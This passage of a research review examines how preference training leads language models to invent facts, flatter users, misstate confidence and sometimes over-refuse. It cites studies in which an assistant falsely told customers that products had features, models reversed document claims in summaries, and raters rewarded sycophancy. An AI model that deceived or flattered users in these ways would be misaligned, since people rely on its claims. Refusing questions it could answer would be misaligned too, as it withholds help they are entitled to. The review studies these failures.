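The result for vagueness suggests that feedback does not always favour specific claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. A reward model might therefore give a high score to a description of a reviewer such as "She values clarity, rigour and a strong argument", although it fits almost any reviewer. Training could thus favour two kinds of uninformative answer, invented details and statements too broad to be wrong.

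Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, includes agreeing too readily with the user. Suppose the writer says of the reviewer, "I think she'll love my long opening," and the model agrees. If the model would also have agreed with the opposite opinion, its answer reflects the writer's hopes and carries no information about the reviewer. A rater who doesn't know the reviewer can't distinguish that answer from informed agreement, and may well find it pleasant.

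People in the rewriting test chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models behaved similarly. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, so flattery may be a greater risk where developers use such judges in place of people. Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models on extra examples in which the biased answer lost. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen flattery slightly less often than people did, and the retraining made them choose it even less.

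### A product feature missing from the listing

The most direct evidence about hidden facts comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*. They tested a shopping assistant that could see a list of features for three products, while the customer could see only the prices. The customer asked for a product with a particular feature. The assistant's listing for the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out or did not specify it. They built 1,200 scenarios of each kind and used another language model to classify what the assistant told the customer.

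The results for Llama-3-8b, a small open model, were as follows. The remaining answers denied that the product had the feature.

| Feature in the listing | Said the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF | Said it was unknown, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Ruled out | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

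The middle row covers cases where the assistant had no information about the feature. Before RLHF it usually admitted this, and afterwards it usually claimed that the product had the feature. Llama-2-7b, an older model, changed in almost the same way, and its rate of invented confirmations rose from 22.3% to 79.1%. False confirmations rose even when the listing ruled the feature out, but the increase was larger when the listing did not specify it.

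In one example, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. The listing showed that two ovens had the button but didn't specify whether the cheapest one did. Before RLHF, the assistant said that the information for the cheapest one was unclear. After RLHF, it said that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

These percentages also show that a customer can learn little from the trained assistant's answers. Before RLHF, when the assistant said a product had a feature, the listing confirmed it about 73% of the time. After RLHF, that fell to about 39%, barely more than the 33% expected from always saying yes, since the three kinds of listing were equally common.

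The two models came from an earlier study by the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations without seeing the feature list. Each training set contained 10,000 such comparisons. The simulated customer could judge how helpful a conversation seemed but could not check a claim about a button, much like the rater who has never heard of the reviewer.

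*RLHS* also reports a later test in which 200 people shopped with the assistants and rated them twice, first after the conversation and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The test compared the RLHF assistant with one trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. The first ratings, collected at the point when ordinary feedback is collected, were nearly equal, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for the RLHF assistant and 3.69 for the other. In the second round, the RLHF assistant's average fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% for the RLHF assistant and 23% for the other.

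These results show that feedback can produce invented facts on a large scale, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots. The models were small and are now old, the training covered a narrow sales task, and the raters were simulated. The effect was also smaller in a broader test with 100 kinds of assistant, where unverified claims rose by about 9.4%, compared with 55.6% in the shopping test.

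*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in larger models, which were asked to summarise documents with claims that contradicted their training. In one 70-billion-parameter model, preference training cut the share of faithful summaries of safety-related documents from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share that reversed the document's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while the share that hedged rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. These reversals distort text the model was given rather than invent claims about hidden facts, but they too give the reader no warning.

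### Lying or indifference

The title *Machine Bullshit* refers to Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which introduced the distinction between liars, who need to know the truth, and bullshitters, who are indifferent to it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's point that bullshit need not be false, because the bullshitter misrepresents his own purpose. A claim about the reviewer's taste could therefore be bullshit even if it were correct.

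Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference to the truth. They asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and what the assistant told customers. An honest assistant scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. An assistant whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1.

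After RLHF, the index rose by about 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had become confused about the products. The measure is rather crude for unspecified features, since the model had to answer the belief question yes or no and could not say that it didn't know.

Researchers disagree about whether Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies to language models. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that the concept is about agents, and a language model isn't one. Liang and colleagues think a model can be said to have "effective" intent and belief, judged by the outcomes it favours and its internal probabilities. *The Polite Liar*, by Bentley DeVilling, avoids the question by defining bullshit by the process that produces it. On that view, training that rewards a good impression and gives no weight to truth produces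 bullshit even if the model isn't an agent.

The objection seems right about Frankfurt's full definition, which includes an attempt to deceive others about one's purpose, because the shopping test does not establish such an attempt. But the test did measure a weaker link between what the assistant could see and what it said, and that result holds whether or not a model can care about anything. "Indifference" is also slightly misleading, because the errors strongly favoured the answer that would please the customer.

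### Rewarding doubt, and the cost

According to *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), earlier work found that standard reward models favour answers that state high confidence. The paper's method instead rewards a model based on how its stated confidence compares with whether its answer was correct. It uses a proper scoring rule, under which a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

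*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This penalty rewards exaggerated confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% confidence but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, fixes the problem, because the average penalty is then 0.21 at 70% confidence and still 0.30 at 100%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a calibration reward of this type to ordinary training. They report that it improved calibration without much loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

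A model's calibrated confidence helps users only if it affects what they read. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a model that answers 50 questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it phrases every answer as plain fact, the user has no warning that 15 of them are wrong.

Reward schemes that favour abstaining over a wrong answer, such as the one in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), risk over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could have answered. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2023, when just telling models to be cautious raised refusals of reasonable requests from 3.5% to 24%.

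*CalibraRL* (2026) offers a way to detect needless abstention by sampling several responses to the same question and checking how often the model is right when it answers. If it is usually right, an "I don't know" was probably unnecessary, and the reward for abstaining on that question should be lower. The study also found many wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.8, so a model that abstains needlessly on some questions can still be overconfident on others.

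Small changes to a reward can have large effects. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) includes a set of questions on which the original model was right only 9.3% of the time and abstained 41.7% of the time. After training with one setting of a reward, the model was right on 21.6% of the questions and abstained on 0.4%. With another setting, it was right on 17.8% and abstained on 39.2%. The first setting produced slightly more right answers, but the model trained with it gave wrong answers to nearly four in five questions.

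All of these methods compare answers with known facts, and *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* concedes that open-ended questions often lack them. Feedback after the outcome, as in *RLHS*, would partly solve this for the reviewer, since a rater could wait for her report. Simulating the report is quicker, and *RLHS* argues that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant said. But a simulated reviewer would presumably behave like an average one, so a confident guess based on the most common complaint would still score well.

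DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* also proposes, but doesn't test, training raters to penalise unjustified assertions. Raters can do this without an answer key. They can't find out whether the reviewer dislikes long introductions, but they can see that neither the writer's message nor any search result contains information about the reviewer. If raters who made this check preferred "I have no information about her" in 70% of comparisons, the reward gap would be the same size as before, 0.85, but in favour of the honest answer.

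## How a model settles between answering and abstaining, and how to detect a guess

Training affects how often a model abstains overall, but on each question the model still has to either answer or say that it has no information. Researchers have partly traced how a few models settle between the two. Their findings suggest that a question about a famous reviewer may be more likely to get an invented answer than a question about an obscure reviewer.

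A model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in a series of layers. A single number rarely means anything on its own, so researchers train a second program to break the lists into features. These are patterns that often match something a person can name, such as basketball or an apology. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model is running and see whether the model's answer changes.

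### How a familiar name overrides the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. When they removed the chat format, the model completed a sentence about him with "Pickleball". In its usual role as an assistant, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

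The apology came from a group of features that the team labelled "can't answer". Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names make it more likely to decline. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

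The team checked this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave one-word replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. For Karpathy, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were active again, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the team suppressed those features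 strongly enough, the model declined.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

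separation = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

The best features worked for all four types of name. One "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the invented player Wilson Brown. When the researchers strengthened this feature in 100 questions about unknown names, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of them. Strengthening a "known" feature had a weaker effect, but in one example it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. The parts of the model that retrieve facts about a name normally attend more to known names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that attention.

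Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing ability to recognise names.

Neither study tested questions about anyone's tastes, so applying the results to the reviewer is an inference. If she is a prominent scholar, or the writer names a famous journal, the name would probably activate known-entity features and weaken the default towards declining. But a model can recognize her name without having seen anything about her taste in introductions. In the Gemma study, two correct facts were enough for a name to count as known, and both could be about a scholar's career. The model might more often say that it doesn't know when the reviewer is obscure. If the writer asks only about "my reviewer", there is no unfamiliar name to encourage caution.

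The evidence from Claude consists of selected case studies. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. The circuit they found is probably only part of the mechanism, and newer models may work differently.

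### A model that answers by default

Some models have the opposite tendency. Kazei's question about the 1968 Oscars comes from ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions released in November 2026. Some are about events after the training cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered them as follows.

| Type of question | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
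| Well-known fact from before the cutoff | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure fact from before the cutoff | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| Event after the cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |
| All questions | 235 | 147 | 402 |

All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff. Nearly all of those questions mention a year, and the refusals typically begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". On questions about earlier events, the model gave 156 wrong answers and never declined. Whether it declined apparently depended more on the date in the question than on whether it had learned the fact. A question about a reviewer's taste usually contains no date, so a model like this would have little reason to decline it.

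Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and declines only when something in the question prompts it to, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2. Kazei searched for a feature that marks confabulation in Qwen but found none, and an invented answer looked like an ordinary answer with the fact missing. Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, was about as accurate overall as Qwen, but it declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. The default therefore seems to depend on post-training, although the models differ in other ways.

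Mentioning 2025 in a question makes a refusal more likely, so Kazei compared the probes described earlier with classifiers that were given only the question. The probes were more accurate by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma. For Llama the margin was 2.2 points, within the variation between test runs.

Predicting whether an answer will be right is a separate problem. On PopQA, the set of factual questions mentioned earlier, a probe of Llama beat the question-only classifiers by about 25 points, while a probe of Qwen beat them by about 4. Some models contain much more usable information about their own likely errors than others. Training such a probe, however, requires questions with known answers.

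Kazei also tried to turn confabulations into refusals by pushing Qwen's internal state in the direction associated with refusing, just before it wrote its first word. With a strong push, 97% of 30 previously wrong answers opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. In the rest, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing it to start with those words, without changing its internal state, had about the same effect. A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, but nearly all the right answers stayed right.

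In Gemma, the push produced refusals in 87% of cases, but only at a strength far outside the model's normal range. At strengths closer to normal, it produced refusals in 30–40% of cases. Pushes in random directions produced refusals in 3–20% of cases.

A cautious opening may be a poor sign of whether a model will abstain or guess. For example, "I can't be certain, but she tends to lose patience with long introductions" hedges but still makes an unsupported claim.

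All the models in Kazei's study are small, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the chatbots most people use. An automated audit of 400 questions about later events also flagged 22 as having wrong answers or false premises and another 43 as ambiguous. The counts of right and wrong answers are therefore approximate, but mistakes in the answer key don't affect the number of refusals.

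### Asking the same question ten times

A user who can't look inside a model can check for guessing by asking it the same question several times, because guessed answers may vary. Farquhar and colleagues measure this variation with semantic entropy, which is low when the answers agree in meaning and high when they differ.

Their method first samples ten answers to the same question. Another language model then sorts the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "She dislikes long introductions" and "Lengthy openings put her off" would go together despite the different wording. The last step calculates

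semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. Researchers who can see the model's probabilities for each word can use those to estimate P(c). Otherwise, the share of the ten answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose the writer asks ten times what the reviewer dislikes most, each time in a new conversation.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
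|---|---|---|---|
| Long introductions | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Jargon | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Too few statistics | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.03 |

The entropy is 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. A writer who had asked only once might have gotten the answer about jargon, with no hint that the next answer would probably be different.

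Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets. When they compared a random right answer with a random wrong one, the wrong answer had the higher entropy about 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Entropy based on exact wording scored only 69%, because it treats a rephrased answer as a different one. Asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true scored 70%, although this method seemed to improve with larger models.

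The researchers also applied the method to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer those questions afresh. When the answers varied, the claim was more likely to be false, and this check worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. A writer could check each claim in a paragraph-long portrait of a reviewer the same way.

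Sorting answers by meaning takes some judgement. In one example, all the answers said a television service began in 1998, but the method separated those that gave the exact day from those that gave only the year. It could also separate "long introductions" from "introductions over two pages".

A more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same guess every time. If it answers all ten times that the reviewer dislikes long introductions, the entropy is zero, even though the model may have no information about her and may only be repeating a common stereotype about reviewers. A model that gives this answer 95% of the time will give it all ten times in about 60% of trials. Training on human preferences could make such repetition more likely, since it can turn a slight tendency to give one answer into a nearly fixed one.

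Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch errors a model makes consistently. For hidden facts, this means that widely varying answers are good evidence of guessing, but agreement is weak evidence of knowledge because it shows only that the model's answer is stable. If the hidden fact is what an evaluator prefers, her actual reports could show whether the answer is true.

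Asking the same question about an invented reviewer in the same field can expose some of these stable guesses. If the answer is still "long introductions", the original answer probably contained nothing specific to the real reviewer. A different answer wouldn't prove that the model knows about the real reviewer, because it might be reacting to the sex or nationality that a name suggests. Farquhar and colleagues mention counterfactual questions as a possible extension of their method but did not test swapping in an invented name.

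### Asking how confident the model is

Asking a model for a confidence figure is quicker than asking it the same question ten times, but asking whether it knows something can be unreliable, at least in small models. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

Larger models can do better when asked to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Fifty of these could be answered only by someone who had been in a certain place or seen a certain object, such as one about the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. On these fifty, the stronger models usually stated a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They were right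 somewhat more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident.

The researchers used the Brier score, where lower is better and a blind guesser who always states 25% would get 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the blind guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

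These results are a good reason to ask for a probability, since a model might state a taste as plain fact but give it a low probability. But the test made guesses unusually easy to recognise. Each question had four options, and the confidence scale marked 25 as a random guess. It is also fairly obvious that no text records the colour of that kiosk. The training text does, however, contain a great deal about what reviewers dislike, so a question about a particular reviewer may look answerable.

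In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match short texts to their writers' ages and sexes and to state their confidence. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written the texts by hand in answer to a question about happiness. The 17-year-old's text was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old's was a joke about hockey tickets, so a reader relying on stereotypes would get them wrong. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

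| Model | Matches that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The least accurate model was also the most confident. Within each model, stated confidence did little to separate right matches from wrong ones. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in a match was unrelated to whether the match was right, even though the model looks almost perfectly calibrated in the table.

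Repeated sampling would have revealed more. Across 42 sessions, DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's text to the 28-year-old 25 times, to the 45-year-old 13 times and to the right person 4 times. Someone who asked once would have seen a confident answer, but would very probably have seen it change if they had asked ten times. Taking the most common answer would not have helped, because it was wrong.

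Multiple choice also made the task easier. When the models had to estimate the teenager's age without a list of options, three never came close, and the best was right only a third of the time. Lee presents the work as a case study, and it used only three texts, chosen to mislead. The signed originals have since been lost, so nobody can recheck the recorded ages. The study shows that a model's confidence can be badly misplaced on a personal fact, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

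Models can also misjudge which problems they can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Part of the gap may arise because a model looking for problems it can solve will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated.

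The estimates were still useful for ranking. About 71% of the time, a problem the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A writer with several claims about a reviewer might use a model's confidence to rank them, though in Lee's test that ranking was mostly uninformative.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on another set of questions and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Across the three studies, the gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.6 models was about 1 percentage point for ages, 16 for these questions and 51 for geometry problems, so a user can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting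 a fixed amount.

One possible reason is that models learn how people express confidence as they learn to write. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty". It adds that users may trust precise numbers too much, even when those numbers are well calibrated on average.

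The wording of the question also matters. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. For deceptive answers, models often gave a low probability of being correct but said they could defend the answer firmly. When human judges compared two deceptive answers, they preferred to follow the one with the firmer defence in 78% of cases. To detect a guess, it is therefore probably better to ask "How likely is it that this is true of her?" than "Do you stand by this?" This finding may not carry over, though, because the models in those experiments often had the information to recognise a false answer, while a model asked about the reviewer has no such information.

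### Asking how the model reached its answer

A user might instead ask the model where its claim came from. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku after it correctly added 36 and 59. One set of the model's features had computed an approximate sum, near 92, and another had computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, these gave 95. When the team asked how it got the answer, the model's explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

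That is how schools teach addition, but the researchers found the model using a different method. They suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, while the features that do the adding developed separately as training improved its answers. A model's account of how it judged a reviewer could likewise fail to describe what it did. "Her published work is very concise, so she probably values brevity" is the kind of reason a person might give, and the model could produce it whether or not her work influenced the claim.

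Detailed self-criticism isn't good evidence either. After most of the matching sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and began 108 by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate model before the reveal. The result shows that a model can describe a bias fluently and still be strongly affected by it, which is a reason for caution when a model audits its own claims about a user. It doesn't show that criticism never helps, because each session was separate and the model had no chance to learn from its mistakes.

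Several studies have nevertheless concluded that models can detect some of their own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such tests need to rule out simpler explanations. A model's report about itself should depend on something an observer couldn't work out from the input alone. It should also come from a process that monitors the model's other processing, and good performance on a task does not show that such a process exists.

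They re-examined an experiment in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its internal numbers. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted one type of label as well as the model did. For another type, they removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. The model therefore didn't need to observe its internal state to succeed in the original experiment.

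Singh and colleagues also questioned an Anthropic experiment in which researchers inserted a concept into the internal state of Claude models, which sometimes detected the change. They couldn't repeat it on Claude, so they tested four open models and added cases in which only the prompt steered the model towards a concept. The models often reported tampering in these cases too, even when the instructions explained the difference between tampering and prompting. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, not that anyone had altered their internal state. Claude might do better, but the original experiment did not include this comparison.

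*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the more favourable conclusion that leading models have some privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond to a given input, although this ability does not carry over easily between tasks. The two papers disagree about whether models can introspect, but even the favourable result would be of limited use to the writer. A model could correctly predict that it will say the reviewer dislikes long introductions and still give a false account of why it says so.

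## How often models invent knowledge

How often a model invents knowledge depends heavily on what it is missing. Some studies test models on facts they may not have learned, and others look for citations to works that don't exist. A few withhold a picture or disable a tool, then check whether the model answers as if it had seen the picture or used the tool. The rates range from below 1% to about 90%.

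### When the model lacks the fact

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources, so each has a known answer, and a model loses nothing by declining. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test uses these two measures:

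accuracy = right answers / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right, so even the most accurate model can give a wrong answer most of the time when it doesn't know the right one.

In September, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, a record at the time, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Out of 1,000 questions, that means it got 672 right and answered 72.6% of the other 328, or 238, wrongly. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, or 654 right answers and 220 wrong ones. The newer model therefore gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions.

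Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 now has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The table compares it with three other recent models, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Percentages marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

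| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Which model is best depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Claude Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but also gives about six times as many wrong answers. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

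Hallucination rates have fallen over the past year, though unevenly. In the original study by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers fell from about 49% of all questions to about 19%. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 81%, the higher accuracy would still have cut wrong answers to about 30%, so more than half of the improvement came from knowing more and the rest from guessing less. The hallucination rate rose from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1, and from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon.

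The choice of questions can also change the rate. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised those that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, and GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely moved. But Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones. Ambiguous questions may have caused some of its earlier errors.

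Companies' own figures can differ greatly from outside measurements. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one from later the same day. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Even the higher figure for Astra is about a twelfth of the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured in the same month.

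Figures this far apart can both be correct because "hallucination rate" has no standard definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with that model, uses the term in more than one way. For typical ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, it means the share of factual claims that contain an error, and gpt-5-thinking's rate was 65% lower than that of OpenAI's earlier o3 model. On SimpleQA without web access, where it means the share of questions answered wrongly, the rate fell only from 46% to 40%. Easy claims in a long answer also lower a per-claim rate.

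Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer that a better-informed model could give. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, instead tests whether models abstain when questions are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. OpenAI reported that o3 abstained on 44% of the questions that called for it, and the newer gpt-5-thinking on 53%. "How will my reviewer react?" is underspecified when the writer gives no information about the reviewer. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

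### When the model lacks a source

Citations are unusually easy to check because the cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases of academic work, used a language model to remove items that were not academic references, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

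Some cited titles had no match even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or works missing from the databases. Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier level as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. This let them estimate how many references are invented without identifying each one. Their estimates for August 2025, the last month they covered, are below.

| Collection | Main content | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
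|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 would be 146,932. This probably underestimates the wider problem, since the method counts only titles that don't exist and would miss a real paper cited for a finding it doesn't contain. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, and it was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. This correlation (0.44) supports the view that language models are the main cause, but doesn't prove it.

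The invented references were also spread across many papers, with only a few in most of them. Papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, while papers in which at least half the references had no match became only slightly more common. Authors probably accepted a model's list of mostly real works without checking each one.

Researchers find far higher rates when they ask models directly for references. Zhao and colleagues review experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the citations they produced. The share is much smaller in published papers because people write many of the references themselves and catch some of the false ones.

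Models may also invent few citations unless asked for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. In a separate set of 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request citations, the models gave no formal citations at all. In Naboulsi's experiments, described earlier, asking for citations also sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models. Asking for evidence of a reviewer's taste could similarly lead a model to invent an interview or review.

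In the same study, the share of citations that were real rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same one. Two models are unlikely to invent the same title by chance, because there are so many possible titles. This check would work much less well for claims about the reviewer, because different models may have learned the same stereotype.

Models seem more likely to attribute invented citations to famous researchers. When Zhao and colleagues could match a non-existent work's listed author to a real person, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real citations. This fits the earlier finding that a familiar name can override Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to decline. However, Zhao and colleagues did not examine any model's internals, and prominent scholars' names may simply appear more often in training text.

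The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He says that most involve fake citations, and that the database also includes some decisions where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

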